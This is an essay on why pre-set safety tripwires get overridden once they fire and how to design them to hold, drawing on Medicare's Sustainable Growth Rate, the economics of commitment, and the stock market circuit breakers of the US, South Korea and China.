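# Designing safety tripwires that survive pressure at the moment they fire

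## What a tripwire consists of and why it gets undone after it fires

A safety tripwire is a rule, set in advance, that a named signal will stop an activity or trigger some other burdensome protective step. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall far enough. Clinical trials end early when interim results cross a preset limit. Some AI developers have made if-then commitments, promising to hold back a model that reaches a stated level of ability until stated safeguards exist. People write these rules while the stop is hypothetical and easy to promise, but the rules become hard to keep when the signal arrives and somebody has to bear the losses.

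The US Congress has had that trouble many times with a single rule. In 1997 it created the Sustainable Growth Rate, a formula for updating the fees that Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older and disabled people, pays to doctors. According to *Medicare Physician Payment Updates and the Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) System* (Hahn and Mulvey, 2012), the formula was created out of concern that the fee schedule alone would not hold spending down. If spending on doctors' services exceeded a target, later fees would fall until the savings covered the excess.

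Spending first exceeded the target in 2002, and Medicare cut doctors' payments by 4.8%. No later cut lasted. The Congressional Research Service's *The Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) and Medicare Physician Payments* (2015) lists 17 laws between 2003 and April 2014 that overrode the formula for periods ranging from one month to two years. Congress needed five of them to cover 2010. President Obama signed the formula's repeal on April 16, 2015 (Congressional Research Service, *The Medicare Access and CHIP Reauthorization Act of 2015*, 2015).

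### The parts, and the ways to undo them

The Medicare formula was about money rather than safety, but it had every part that a safety tripwire has.

| Part | What it is | In the Medicare formula |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | The quantity that someone measures | Medicare's spending on doctors' services |
| Threshold | The level at which the tripwire fires | A target meant to keep that spending roughly constant relative to national income |
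| Evidence standard | What someone must show, and how surely, before the threshold counts as crossed | Arithmetic: a weighted mix of yearly and cumulative spending, compared with the matching targets |
| Response | The stop or other protective step | An across-the-board fee cut, with a limit of 7% a year |
| Holder | The person or body that decides whether the tripwire has fired and whether the stop stands | Nobody on paper, Congress in practice |
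| Release condition | What must happen before the activity may resume | Savings bring spending back in line with the target |
| Amendment rule | Who may change the tripwire, how, and from when | Congress, by ordinary law, at once or even backdated |

A tripwire is an automatic rule if its response follows from the signal without any further decision. Medicare's was automatic, but this did little to protect it, because the legislators who heard the doctors' complaints could also change the law by an ordinary vote. They could even do so after an override had expired. One ran out on May 31, 2010, and the next became law on June 25, which Congress backdated to June 1.

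The holder of a tripwire can reverse it in four ways: declining to declare that it has fired, waiving the response for this occasion, rewriting or withdrawing the rule, or ending the stop before the release condition is met. Congress used the last three. The 17 overrides were waivers, and the repeal withdrew the rule. The 2003 law ended the one real cut long before anyone had recovered the money, giving doctors a 1.4% raise while the overspend was still growing. Congress could not decline to declare that the tripwire had fired, because anyone could do the sum. That kind of reversal requires an evidence standard loose enough to argue about, or a holder who would rather not look. Even an undisputed signal doesn't settle what happens after detection, a question the strategist Fred Iklé asked about arms control agreements.

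Each waiver also made the next one harder to refuse, because it suspended the cut but left the overspend on the books, where it grew. With cuts limited to 7% a year, recovering the money began to take more than ten years, so from 2006 Congress required in each override that the next update be calculated as if the override had never happened. The postponed cuts then built up into a single large one. Government actuaries put the cut due in January 2012 at 27.4%, nearly six times the cut doctors had absorbed ten years before.

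It also made repeal harder. Budget forecasters had to assume that the law would take effect as written, so abolishing the cuts counted as new spending even though nobody expected them to happen. A July 2012 estimate put the cost of a simple freeze at $273.3 billion over ten years. By February 2013, after several years of slow growth in doctors' bills, the estimate had dropped to $138 billion.

The formula may have been of some use even though Congress kept overriding it. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB 2015), which campaigns for lower deficits, calculated that Congress had offset 98% of the cost of the overrides since 2004 with savings elsewhere, and credited the formula with $165 billion of deficit reduction. On this view, the threatened cut worked as a recurring deadline for finding savings. The group conceded that some of the savings were gimmicks and that many came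 with a ten-year lag. The Congressional Research Service is more guarded, noting that some overrides had no offset and that every one of them carried other provisions that added to spending. Still, a tripwire that fails to stop anything may force its holder to give something up in order to continue.

### Why the plan changes on the day

People undo tripwires for several separate reasons, which call for different remedies. Weak will is only part of the explanation, and one of the reasons is a good one.

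Economists call a precise version of weak will present bias, which means giving extra weight to whatever happens now. Suppose that stopping causes a loss of 10 on the day and prevents a later loss of 15, and that the holder weights anything later than now at 0.6. Months ahead, both losses are in the future, so the 0.6 applies to both and cancels, and the holder prefers to stop because 15 is more than 10. On the day, the loss from stopping counts in full while the later loss counts for 0.6 × 15 = 9, so the holder prefers not to stop. The holder has learned nothing new and has the same tastes as before, so the preference has changed only because the date has. This is time inconsistency, in which a plan that was best when made is no longer what its maker prefers when the time comes to carry it out.

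In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956), the economist Robert Strotz worked out when this happens. In his model, a person at date τ values a plan by adding up the satisfaction it brings at each date t, multiplied by a weight λ(t − τ) that depends on how far away t is. A person who is free to reconsider will stick to the plan only when the weight shrinks by the same proportion with every unit of time, so that λ(t) = kᵗ for some constant k. Then the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, and the person has no reason to change the plan. The 0.6 rule fails this test because a person in 1956 weights the two years equally, but by 1957 gives 1958 only three fifths as much weight as 1957.

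According to Strotz, a person who foresees this can do one of two things. One is to precommit, either by making the future choice irrevocable or "by contriving a penalty for his future self." In the example, an immediate penalty of 2 for reversing is enough, because going on now costs 9 + 2 = 11, while stopping costs 10.

The margin is small, though. If the holder thinks the penalty is less than 50% likely to be collected, its expected value falls below 1 and the holder again prefers to go on. If the loss from stopping turns out to be 12 instead of 10, stopping is still worthwhile by the original calculation (15 to 12), but the penalty is no longer enough to make the holder stop (11 to 12). A penalty that arrives later is also multiplied by the same 0.6 as the harm.

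Strotz's alternative is consistent planning, which means discarding every plan you know you will not follow and picking the best of the rest. In advance, a partial stop that costs 5 and prevents a harm of 9 looks worse than the full stop, because its net gain is 4 rather than 5. But the holder will go through with the partial stop even without a penalty, because at the moment it fires the prevented harm still counts for 5.4 against the cost of 5. A modest tripwire that the holder will follow may therefore do more good than an ambitious one.

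Even a perfectly patient holder can face the same reversal, because the promise may have been meant to influence other people, who have since acted. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain, where the best outcome is that nobody builds. A government could achieve this by refusing to put up dams and levees, if people believed the refusal. But once the houses are there, protecting them is the better policy. People know this in advance, so they build, and army engineers then put up the dams and levees. Patents have the same structure. Once an invention exists, society does best by letting everyone copy it, but if a government allowed this each time, people would soon invent less.

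The formal version has two periods. What people do in the first, x₁, depends partly on the policy they expect in the second, π₂. A policymaker who waits until the second period to choose π₂ takes x₁ as given, and so ignores the effect that π₂ had on x₁ through people's expectations. The late choice matches the early one only if that effect is zero or x₁ doesn't affect the final outcome. A series of later decisions can turn out worse than a fixed rule even if each is correct on its own terms, a fault that Kydland and Prescott say is "not due to myopia."

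Many tripwires are partly threats, and this is their weakness. A rule that will shut a plant if its emissions pass a limit works mainly by influencing the operator's choices beforehand. If the emissions pass the limit anyway, the shutdown comes too late to deter that breach, and the regulator sees lost output and angry workers. The remaining reason to shut the plant is the effect on the next operator. That effect is real, but nobody involved in the decision is being pressed to consider it.

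The two economists propose that rules be simple enough that a departure from them is obvious, and slow to change "in all but emergency situations". They suggest that Congress could legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years. The exception for emergencies is sensible, but it is awkward for tripwires, because the day one fires will usually look like an emergency.

Sunk costs are another reason a tripwire gets undone. Once money has been spent on a bad project, someone who correctly ignores that spending may find that finishing would lose less money than stopping. This is almost the reverse of the sunk cost fallacy, in which people continue because they have already spent so much. In the model in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995), a bank cannot tell good projects from poor ones at the start. Each project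 needs one unit of capital per period, and a good one finishes after one period while a poor one needs two. Suppose a finished poor project returns 1.5 to the bank. It loses 0.5 overall, so the bank should never have funded it. But after the first period, stopping would lose 1 and continuing would lose only 0.5, so the bank continues. Borrowers with poor projects foresee this and apply, which they would not do if they believed the bank's threat to stop.

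In this model, dividing up the money restores the threat. If the first bank has only one unit to lend, the second must come from another lender, who cannot see how carefully the first has monitored the project. The first bank must now share the proceeds, so it monitors less carefully, the finished project is worth less, and the return may fall below the 1 that a further loan would cost. If it does, nobody refinances, and borrowers with poor projects stay away. The remedy works by making continuation less valuable, so it also turns away projects that are slow but very profitable. But it shifts attention from the holder's character to who controls the resources needed to continue.

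Rivals also weaken the case for stopping. If one party stops and its competitors do not, it bears the whole loss from stopping and may prevent only part of the harm. Suppose a unilateral stop in the earlier example prevents half of the 15. Stopping then prevents 7.5 of harm at a loss of 10, so it is the worse choice even for a holder with no present bias, both in advance and when the tripwire fires. Because drafters can foresee this, some tripwires include an escape clause, a written exception that lets the bound party go on if others do. The clause makes the incentive to continue explicit, but it also leaves the decision to whoever judges what the rivals are doing, and the bound party will rarely judge that impartially.

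Finally, the rule may turn out to be wrong. Congress had some reason to think this about Medicare's payment formula. The original target followed each year's economic growth, which is volatile, and after the 2001 recession Congress replaced it with a ten-year average. The American Action Forum's *Explaining the Medicare Sustainable Growth Rate* counts this among the sensible repairs. By 2012, the payment rate implied by the formula was 33% below its 1998 level, according to the same think tank. A rate like that is no longer much of a guide to what a doctor's visit should cost. Reversal can be the right decision when the harm a tripwire guards against proves smaller than its designers believed, or when the signal no longer tracks the harm, so a design that makes reversal impossible is a bad one.

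The worked example shows that a penalty can be too large. Suppose the cost of stopping stays at 10 and the harm varies. With a penalty of 4, a holder who weights the future at 0.6 will stop exactly when the harm is greater than 10, which is what the same person would have chosen in advance. With a penalty of 2, the holder does not stop for harms between 10 and about 13. With a penalty of 6, the holder stops for any harm above about 7, including some that are smaller than the cost of stopping. Strotz thought that uncertainty of this kind, about future tastes and opportunities, was why people do not bind themselves more often.

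However, a holder acting on any of the other motives will also claim to have learned something. One rough test is whether the new fact would have changed the rule if it had come to light in a year when no cut was due. The ten-year average passes this test, but a one-month waiver that was signed two days after the previous one lapsed and left the formula unchanged fails it.

### Who holds the rope

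A penalty for reversing needs someone to impose it who is hard to persuade to waive it. This is the central point of economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which gives the example of a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Saying "not a dollar more" convinces nobody, so the buyer gives up the freedom to pay more by making an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Paying $17,000 would then cost the buyer $22,000 in total, more than the house is worth to them, so the seller has to take $16,000 or lose the sale.

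Schelling points out that the seller can find the third party and offer a modest sum for releasing the buyer from the bet. The contract moves the negotiation to the third party, "in the hope that the third party will be less available." The commitment is stronger if the third party is hard to reach, or if there are many such bets with many people. Alternatively, an agent can carry instructions from a board that cannot meet again for months, or the buyer can stake a reputation, which works only if both the promise and the eventual outcome are public.

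A commitment hardly exists without a third party. *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (Schelling, 1982), a lecture on people who try to govern their own later behavior, explains that in law a promise needs a recipient, who can always release the person who made it. If I promise myself never to smoke, I can let myself off whenever I want a cigarette. Nor will American law let a client bind a weight-loss clinic to hold the client who later asks to leave. The law mostly offers delay instead, through two readings of a bill, notice periods, and marriage license offices that open only in the daytime. Delay defeats an impulse that fades before the wait is over. It would do much less against pressure that lasts for years, like that of the doctors on Congress.

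In the lecture, Schelling also raises the harder question of whether the earlier self deserves to win. He opens with Captain Ahab in an early film of *Moby Dick*, pleading not to be burned as three sailors hold him down and the blacksmith brings a hot iron to the stump of his leg. Although Ahab later shows no grievance, Schelling comes to doubt that the case is easy. The person who says beforehand "burn me, whatever I say" is not in pain, and is no more impartial than the one who is, so siding with the earlier Ahab is not neutral. The people who design a tripwire have the same bias, since they set the rule when they had nothing to lose by stopping.

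The best-known image of self-binding is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast and plug their ears so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. Ulysses gives his crew two contradictory orders, and Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, reports often asking graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The philosopher Jon Elster built a theory on the story in his 1979 book, *Ulysses and the Sirens*, and extended it from people to states, so that independent central banks and fixed election dates could count as a democracy binding itself in the same way.

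Elster later took much of this back in *Ulises revisitado*, an essay published in Spanish, and again in his book *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). The Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip had objected that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster calls that too extreme but nearer the truth than the old view. The French constitution of 1791, for example, barred the king from bringing troops within about 59 kilometers of the legislature without its consent. The assembly wrote this rule without the king's involvement, after Louis XVI had massed soldiers around Versailles. Similarly, a bare majority of 51% that favors property rights and expects to lose its lead can write those rights into the constitution and require a two-thirds vote to remove them, binding its successors.

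Genuine cases of self-binding do exist. Hungary's constitution-makers of 1989 and 1990 set up a strong court with power to strike down parliament's own laws, while Romania's assembly, a year later, kept the power to overturn its court's decisions. But Elster observes that a person can ask an outside institution to enforce a commitment, whereas a whole society has nothing outside it to do so, apart from bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. Constitutions can therefore only make change slow and difficult. In Norway, one parliament must propose an amendment and another must adopt it. Bulgaria requires three-quarters majorities in three votes on three different days, with a slower path for proposals that fall short. A weak amendment rule gives little protection. When India's supreme court struck down laws as unconstitutional, parliament regularly responded by amending the constitution,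 which the rules allowed.

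## Trading halts on US stock exchanges since 1988

US stock exchanges stop all trading when share prices fall far enough in a single day. They adopted this rule, known to traders as the market-wide circuit breaker, in 1988. By the end of 2020 it had fired on five days, and each time the exchanges halted trading as required and did not try to resume early.

The rule was a response to the crash of October 1987. On Monday, October 19, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6%. Tuesday was in some ways worse, according to *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998), a staff study by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. By midday, sell orders outnumbered buy orders by so much that trading stopped in one stock after another. Several options and futures exchanges suspended trading without coordinating,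 and rumors spread that clearinghouses, the firms that guarantee payment between traders, had failed. Prices then rallied, and the Dow closed up 6%.

A presidential task force under Nicholas Brady reported on the crash in January 1988. It observed that the markets had stopped anyway, in disorder, and argued that exchanges should plan and coordinate their halts instead of depending on "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure." This reasoning makes a halt much easier to accept. In a bad enough crash, continued trading may be impossible, so the alternative to a planned stop is an unplanned one, not the continued trading that someone deciding whether to honor a tripwire would normally consider. The planned stop then does little more harm than the one it replaces.

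When they approved the rule, the regulators also said they were not trying to prevent prices from reaching new levels, so nobody could call a halt a failure merely because prices kept falling afterwards.

### How the rule works now

The rule now compares the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, with its previous day's close. If the index closed at 5,000 yesterday, today's levels are as follows.

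| Fall from previous close | Index level | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (Level 1) | 4,650 | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 13% (Level 2) | 4,350 | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 20% (Level 3) | 4,000 | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

Level 1 and Level 2 can each halt trading only once a day. If the index drops to 4,650, recovers after the halt and then falls to 4,650 again, trading continues unless the index reaches 4,350.

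*Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes how a halt works. Before the market opens, a central data processor calculates the day's three levels. From 9:30 a.m. it receives a new value of the index every second, and when the index has fallen 7% it sends out a breach message. The exchange that lists each stock then sends a halt message for that stock, and all other stock exchanges and the options exchanges also stop trading. Fifteen minutes later the listing exchanges send messages to resume and hold auctions to set new opening prices. The New York Stock Exchange opens a conference call with other exchanges and regulators when a halt looks likely, but the people on the call have no decisions to make.

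### The first firing

The original rules stopped trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours if it fell 400, which in 1988 meant declines of 12% and 19%. The officials who proposed these thresholds expected quarterly reviews to keep them in line with the index. But the exchanges left them unchanged for more than eight years while share prices climbed, and by July 1996 a decline of only 4.5% was enough to trigger the first halt.

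The exchanges halved the length of the halts that month but kept the thresholds. That November, the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Urges Markets to Ease Circuit Breakers* reported that the SEC wanted trading to stop only in declines of "historic proportions". By then, 250 points had shrunk to 4.1% of the Dow. Early in 1997 the exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points.

Nobody yet knew whether circuit breakers would work. In a speech on October 14, 1997, Federal Reserve governor Susan Phillips questioned why people counted them among the successes of the reforms that followed the crash. Phillips (1997), in *Circuit Breakers*, pointed out that the exchanges had never used them, and so had never had to restart trading after one was triggered.

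On October 27, 1997, as worries about Asian economies spread to New York, the Dow fell 350 points by 2:36 p.m. and trading stopped for half an hour. It resumed at 3:06, and 24 minutes later the index was down 550 points. A drop of that size required a one-hour halt, but only half an hour of the trading day remained, so the market closed early with the Dow down 7.18%.

SEC staff reconstructed the day from trading records and interviewed traders at the twelve most active brokerage firms and three large mutual fund groups. Every firm thought the 350-point halt had come too early. The Dow was down only 4.54% at that point, a loss it had matched on 11 earlier days since 1945, and trading was orderly. Most traders waited out the half hour. They objected more strongly to the early close, which prevented some firms from unwinding positions before the end of the day. One firm lost more than $1 million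 on an options position it could not close. Traders said the losses could have been severe if the same thing had happened on a day when many options expired.

The rule may also have made the fall worse. Between 3:06 and 3:30, large company stocks fell ten times faster than they had during the morning. Nearly all the firms attributed this to what traders call the magnet effect, in which prices are drawn towards a threshold as they approach it. SEC staff thought this was possible but would not conclude it from a single afternoon. The next day the Dow fell another 188 points before recovering to close up 337.

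### Changing the rule afterwards

Complaints of this kind contributed to a revision that took almost six months, though they might have led to a reversal if someone had had the power to act on them at 3:30 p.m. Exchange officials met regulators in November, and at a Senate hearing in January 1998 most senators strongly favored keeping markets open. New thresholds took effect in April. The exchanges set them in percentages instead of points, so the rule could no longer tighten automatically as prices rose.

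| Approved | Falls that stop trading | Equivalent percentages at the time | Length of stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 and 400 Dow points | 12% and 19% | 1 hour; 2 hours |
| July 1996 | 250 and 400 Dow points | 4.5% and 7% | 30 minutes; 1 hour |
| January 1997 | 350 and 550 Dow points | About 5.4% and 8.5% | 30 minutes; 1 hour |
| April 1998 | 10%, 20% and 30% of the Dow | The same | Up to 1 hour; up to 2 hours; rest of day |
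| May 2012 | 7%, 13% and 20% of the S&P 500 | The same | 15 minutes; 15 minutes; rest of day |

Some people came to consider the 1998 thresholds too high. In the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, the Dow dropped about 9% and rebounded within minutes, without reaching the 10% threshold for a halt. Even a 10% fall would not have halted trading, because the lowest threshold stopped applying at 2:30 p.m. and the plunge began at 2:32. Regulators approved the present thresholds in 2012, and the exchanges put them into effect in 2013. The new rules also replaced the Dow with the much broader S&P 500 and extended the hours in which a halt could happen.

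According to the working group's own account, the thresholds swung between wide and narrow until the industry decided, in effect, to "split the difference." Nobody has derived 7% from a theory of how markets fail. A threshold can evidently be somewhat arbitrary and still hold, provided everyone knows it beforehand.

Each change applied only to later trading days, unlike the overrides of Medicare's payment formula, which Congress could backdate. To change the circuit breaker, the exchanges must file a proposal with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and then decides. When they asked to make the 2012 version permanent, the process took from July 2, 2021 to March 16, 2022. An exchange that wants to end a 15-minute halt early therefore cannot change the rule in time.

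Until that decision, the SEC had approved each version of the rule only as a pilot with an expiry date. The exchanges could have let it lapse, but they kept renewing it. Under the permanent version, described in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), the exchanges must send the SEC an analysis and recommendations within six months of any halt, and must also review the rule whenever the market falls 5%. The SEC had held up the original proposal partly because it did not provide for continuing assessment. People who dislike a halt can therefore raise their objections in the review, after they have complied with the halt.

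### Four halts in March 2020

The 2012 thresholds first triggered trading halts as the Covid-19 pandemic reached the United States. The S&P 500 fell 7% on four days within a week and a half.

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
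| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

On March 16 the halt began one second after the opening bell, before most of the index's stocks had traded. A task force of exchanges, regulators and trading firms later considered ruling out halts so early in the day but decided against it.

More than 9,000 stocks and funds and about 900,000 options contracts stopped trading each time. Roughly 5,000 options trades still went through after the halts began, and the options exchanges cancelled them under existing error rules. CME, the Chicago exchange that trades futures on the S&P 500, did not receive the automatic messages, so its staff listened for the announcement on the conference call and stopped trading manually. That took about a minute, during which some 4,400 contracts were traded. Every stock in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt.

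It is harder to establish whether the halts calmed the market. The working group measured how much quoted prices moved from one second to the next on the four days, and compared this with January 2020 and with the other turbulent days between late February and the start of May. Prices moved more on the halt days, but settled after trading resumed. The group also added together the shares traded in the opening and reopening auctions on the three mornings with early halts, and found about as many as in a normal January opening, so buyers had not left. It concluded that the halts had apparently calmed the market and done no harm.

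The SEC accepted only the second half of that claim and called the evidence on volatility inconclusive. Three of the halts came so early in the day that there was almost no earlier trading to compare with the trading afterwards. Price swings are usually largest at the opening and then fade whether or not trading halts, and in some less heavily traded stocks they seem to have grown after the market reopened. The SEC also had less at stake in the finding than the working group, which consisted of exchanges and their industry advisers.

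A study by the World Federation of Exchanges, which represents exchanges and so is not a neutral source either, used detailed records of trades and quotes around the four halts. According to DerivSource, it found that on average returns stabilized, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative once trading resumed. But the SEC's difficulty applies here too. Markets halt only in turmoil, and turmoil tends to subside, so a calmer market afterwards does not prove that the halt calmed it.

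In 2016, an SEC advisory panel suggested returning the lowest threshold to 10%, citing signs that Chinese traders had rushed to sell as their market approached a 7% halt. The working group saw no such pattern in the American data. On March 11, for example, the S&P 500 fell 6.07% and no further. The group therefore kept the threshold at 7%.

### A threshold that fires often

South Korea has recently used a similar rule much more often. Its thresholds are falls of 8%, 15% and 20% that last more than a minute, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). The lower two stop trading for 20 minutes, followed by a ten-minute auction, and the highest closes the market for the day. The country's main index, the KOSPI, triggered the rule on July 28, 2026, when it fell 8.04% as the chipmakers Samsung Electronics and SK hynix lost 9% and 11%, and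 triggered it again the next day. By then the exchange had halted the market at least eight times that year, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026).

The S&P 500, by comparison, fell 7% or more within a day only 16 times between 1962 and early 2021. In 1996 the SEC wanted halts reserved for historic declines. By that standard, the Korean threshold looks too low for a market in which two companies can drag down the whole index. Still, the exchange kept applying it. Apparently, a halt that ends in half an hour can fire too often and still be observed.

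### Why obedience was easy

The rule withstands pressure largely because it leaves little to discuss. An outside company, S&P Dow Jones Indices, calculates the index from public prices, so a trader who feels that the market has not really fallen 7% has nobody to persuade. The working group considered using the price of a fund or futures contract as the signal instead, but rejected the idea because a burst of orders in a single product could push its price away from the market's true level and trigger a halt by mistake.

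The halt also takes up only fifteen minutes, less than 4% of a normal trading day, and everyone knows to the second when it will end. On March 18, 2020, the New York Stock Exchange announced at the start of the halt that trading would resume at 13:11:17. Because the end time is fixed, nobody has to certify that the danger has passed, and nobody can gain by pressing someone to say it has.

Finally, exchanges don't lose business to their rivals during a halt, because the rivals halt too. If the New York Stock Exchange halted alone, orders would move to a competitor, giving it a strong reason not to halt next time. There are signs of this problem where markets are not fully coordinated. As the stock market neared its early close in 1997, some selling seems to have shifted from stocks to futures, where orders went through faster. In October 2020, CME widened its overnight price limits from 5%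 to 7% to match the stock market's lowest halt threshold.

These features may not work as well in tripwires that guard against slower and more damaging dangers. The American rule has never had to halt trading for weeks. Its most disruptive use was in 1997, when it closed the market half an hour early, and within six months regulators had made such a close much less likely. By March 2021, when the working group reported, no day had reached the 13% or 20% thresholds of the current rule. People have always obeyed the circuit breaker, but it has only required short stops, so its perfect record is weaker evidence for these features than it appears.

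### Improvising in the nickel market

Managers at the London Metal Exchange had to decide what to do during the emergency itself. On March 7, 2022, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, nickel closed at about $48,000 a tonne, up two thirds in a day. Companies that had bet on a lower price, above all the Chinese metals group Tsingshan, faced enormous losses. Early the next morning the price passed $100,000. The exchange suspended nickel trading at 8:15 a.m., then cancelled all nickel trades made since midnight, worth around $12 billion. The market stayed shut until March 16.

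The managers cancelled the trades because the exchange's clearinghouse calculated that, at those prices, it would have to demand almost $20 billion in additional collateral and several of its members would default. But cancelling the trades meant choosing who would bear the loss. Sellers who had agreed that morning to deliver nickel at very high prices lost their profits, and the buyers escaped their losses. A trading halt in New York leaves earlier trades in place, and nobody can know whom the rule will hurt when it is written.

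Two of the losers, the hedge fund Elliott and the trading firm Jane Street, sued for about $472 million. The High Court in London dismissed their claims in November 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision in October 2024. The judges found that the exchange's rules allowed it to cancel the trades and that it had used this power lawfully. But the Financial Conduct Authority, the British regulator, fined the exchange £9.2 million in March 2025 for inadequate controls. The exchange had price bands that automatically blocked orders too far from recent prices, but relatively junior staff on duty overnight had switched them off while the price was climbing.

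US exchanges are about to rely more on their own discretion, at least at night. They were due to start overnight trading late on Sunday, December 6, 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). The market-wide circuit breaker applies only from 9:30 a.m., and *Market-wide circuit breakers*, by the trading firm Optiver, calls for coordinated halts in the extended hours too. In Nasdaq's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026), the exchanges proposed temporary price limits on each stock for the night session. From 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., a stock could not trade more than 20% below the lower of its official close and its last sale price as of 7:45 p.m., or more than 20% above the higher of the two. A stock that closed at $100 and last sold for $96 could trade between $76.80 and $120. If orders kept arriving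 outside that range, the exchange that lists the stock could, at its discretion, suspend trading in it for the rest of the night.

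## China's stock market circuit breaker of January 2016

China tried a stricter version of the American rule in January 2016 and gave it up after four trading days. The exchanges stopped trading every time the rule required it. But many traders sold faster as a halt came closer, because they feared it would leave them unable to sell. The regulator decided the rule was doing more harm than good.

The circuit breaker was a response to a stock market crash in the summer of 2015. The CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, lost 45% between June and August, according to Jian, Zhu and colleagues in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*. The exchanges published a draft rule in September and announced the final version on December 4. HKEX's *New Circuit Breaker to Apply to Stock Connect's Northbound Trading* (2015) explained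 to investors in Hong Kong that if the index moved 5% up or down from its previous close, trading would stop for 15 minutes and resume with an auction. A 7% move, or a 5% move in the last 15 minutes of trading, would close the market for the day.

Wenhui Daily (2015) reported that the exchanges cut the first halt from the draft's 30 minutes to 15 because investors found 30 too long. Some also doubted that the market needed the rule, since China already barred most individual shares from moving more than 10% in a day. Officials answered that these limits had failed to steady the market that summer. The exchanges kept the limits and added the new halts.

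### Four trading days

| | Monday, January 4 | Thursday, January 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Index down 5%, trading stops | 1:12 p.m. | 9:42 a.m. |
| Trading resumes | 1:27 p.m. | 9:57 a.m. |
| Index down 7%, market closes | 1:33 p.m. | 9:58 a.m. |
| Normal close | 3:00 p.m. | 3:00 p.m. |

January 4 was the rule's first trading day. *China stocks tank, triggers circuit breaker* (Sweeney and Shen, 2016) reported that prices fell after weak economic data was released. When the first halt ended, trading volume jumped to its highest of the day, according to Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016). Investors were trying to sell before a 7% fall closed the market, and their selling caused that fall within seven minutes.

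The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) defended the rule before trading began the next morning. Its spokesman said that the halt had calmed the market somewhat and that investors needed time to adjust to an unfamiliar system, according to Science and Technology Daily's *证监会发声明 回应大股东减持、熔断机制* (2016).

Tuesday and Wednesday passed without a halt. On Thursday the index opened 1.66% down, never rose above that level, and reached the first threshold in 12 minutes. After trading resumed, it reached the second in a minute or two. The exchanges' systems took about a minute to stop trading each time, so the index fell past each threshold and was down 5.38% at the first halt and 7.21% at the second. Tang (2016), a reporter for Wenhui Daily, described nearly 2,000 shares stuck at their daily limits by the close.

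That evening the exchanges suspended the rule from January 8, with the CSRC's approval. The CSRC denied that the rule was the main reason for the slump, but conceded that "the negative effect of the mechanism outweighed its positive effect", according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016). Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016) describes the rule as the shortest-lived trading rule in the history of China's markets.

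Nobody reopened the market early on either day, but the regulator withdrew the rule overnight. An American exchange would have had to file a proposal and wait for public comment before doing the same.

### How a halt can speed up a fall

The CSRC blamed a "magnet effect" in a statement that Langer (2016) reproduced in rough translation in *Kina lemper på handels restriktioner for aktier*. Traders in New York had suspected the same effect in 1997. The following example uses invented numbers to show how it could work.

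Suppose a fund wants to sell two blocks of shares today. Large sales push the price down, so selling both blocks at once costs the fund 4, while selling them a few hours apart costs 1 each. The fund therefore normally waits to sell the second block. But if the market closes before then, the fund is left with shares it can't sell until tomorrow, at a cost of 9. If the chance of a closure is p, waiting costs 1 + (1 − p) × 1 + p × 9 on average, or 2 + 8p. When p is above 25%, selling everything now costs less. This larger sale pushes the index closer to the threshold that closes the market, which raises p for everyone else, so another fund that was waiting when p was 20% may now sell too.

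*Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) formalizes this argument in a model with two periods and traders who have no private information about the value of shares but must trade for outside reasons. If trading cannot be halted, they divide their orders between the periods. If a halt is possible and the price is approaching the threshold, they move orders forward, which makes prices swing more and a halt more likely. In a version where the halt covers both a main market and a smaller one, some traders move to the smaller market, so price swings grow there and shrink on the main market.

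Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, found a magnet effect without assuming that anyone has to sell. In their model, two groups of investors who disagree about a stock's prospects trade that stock and a safe bond. The stock pays out once, at the end of the day. If the price falls a set percentage below its starting level, the stock market closes for the rest of the day. Trading is otherwise continuous and free of defects.

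While the market is open, the price lies between the two groups' valuations, closer to that of the richer group. If optimists value the stock at 100 and own 90% of the wealth, while pessimists value it at 90, the price is about 99. The optimists have borrowed to buy extra stock, which is safe as long as they can sell some whenever the price drops. They can't sell while the market is closed, and a further fall in the stock's value could then bankrupt them, so they have to sell the extra stock before the closure. The pessimists will pay only 90 for it, so the price is 90 when the market closes.

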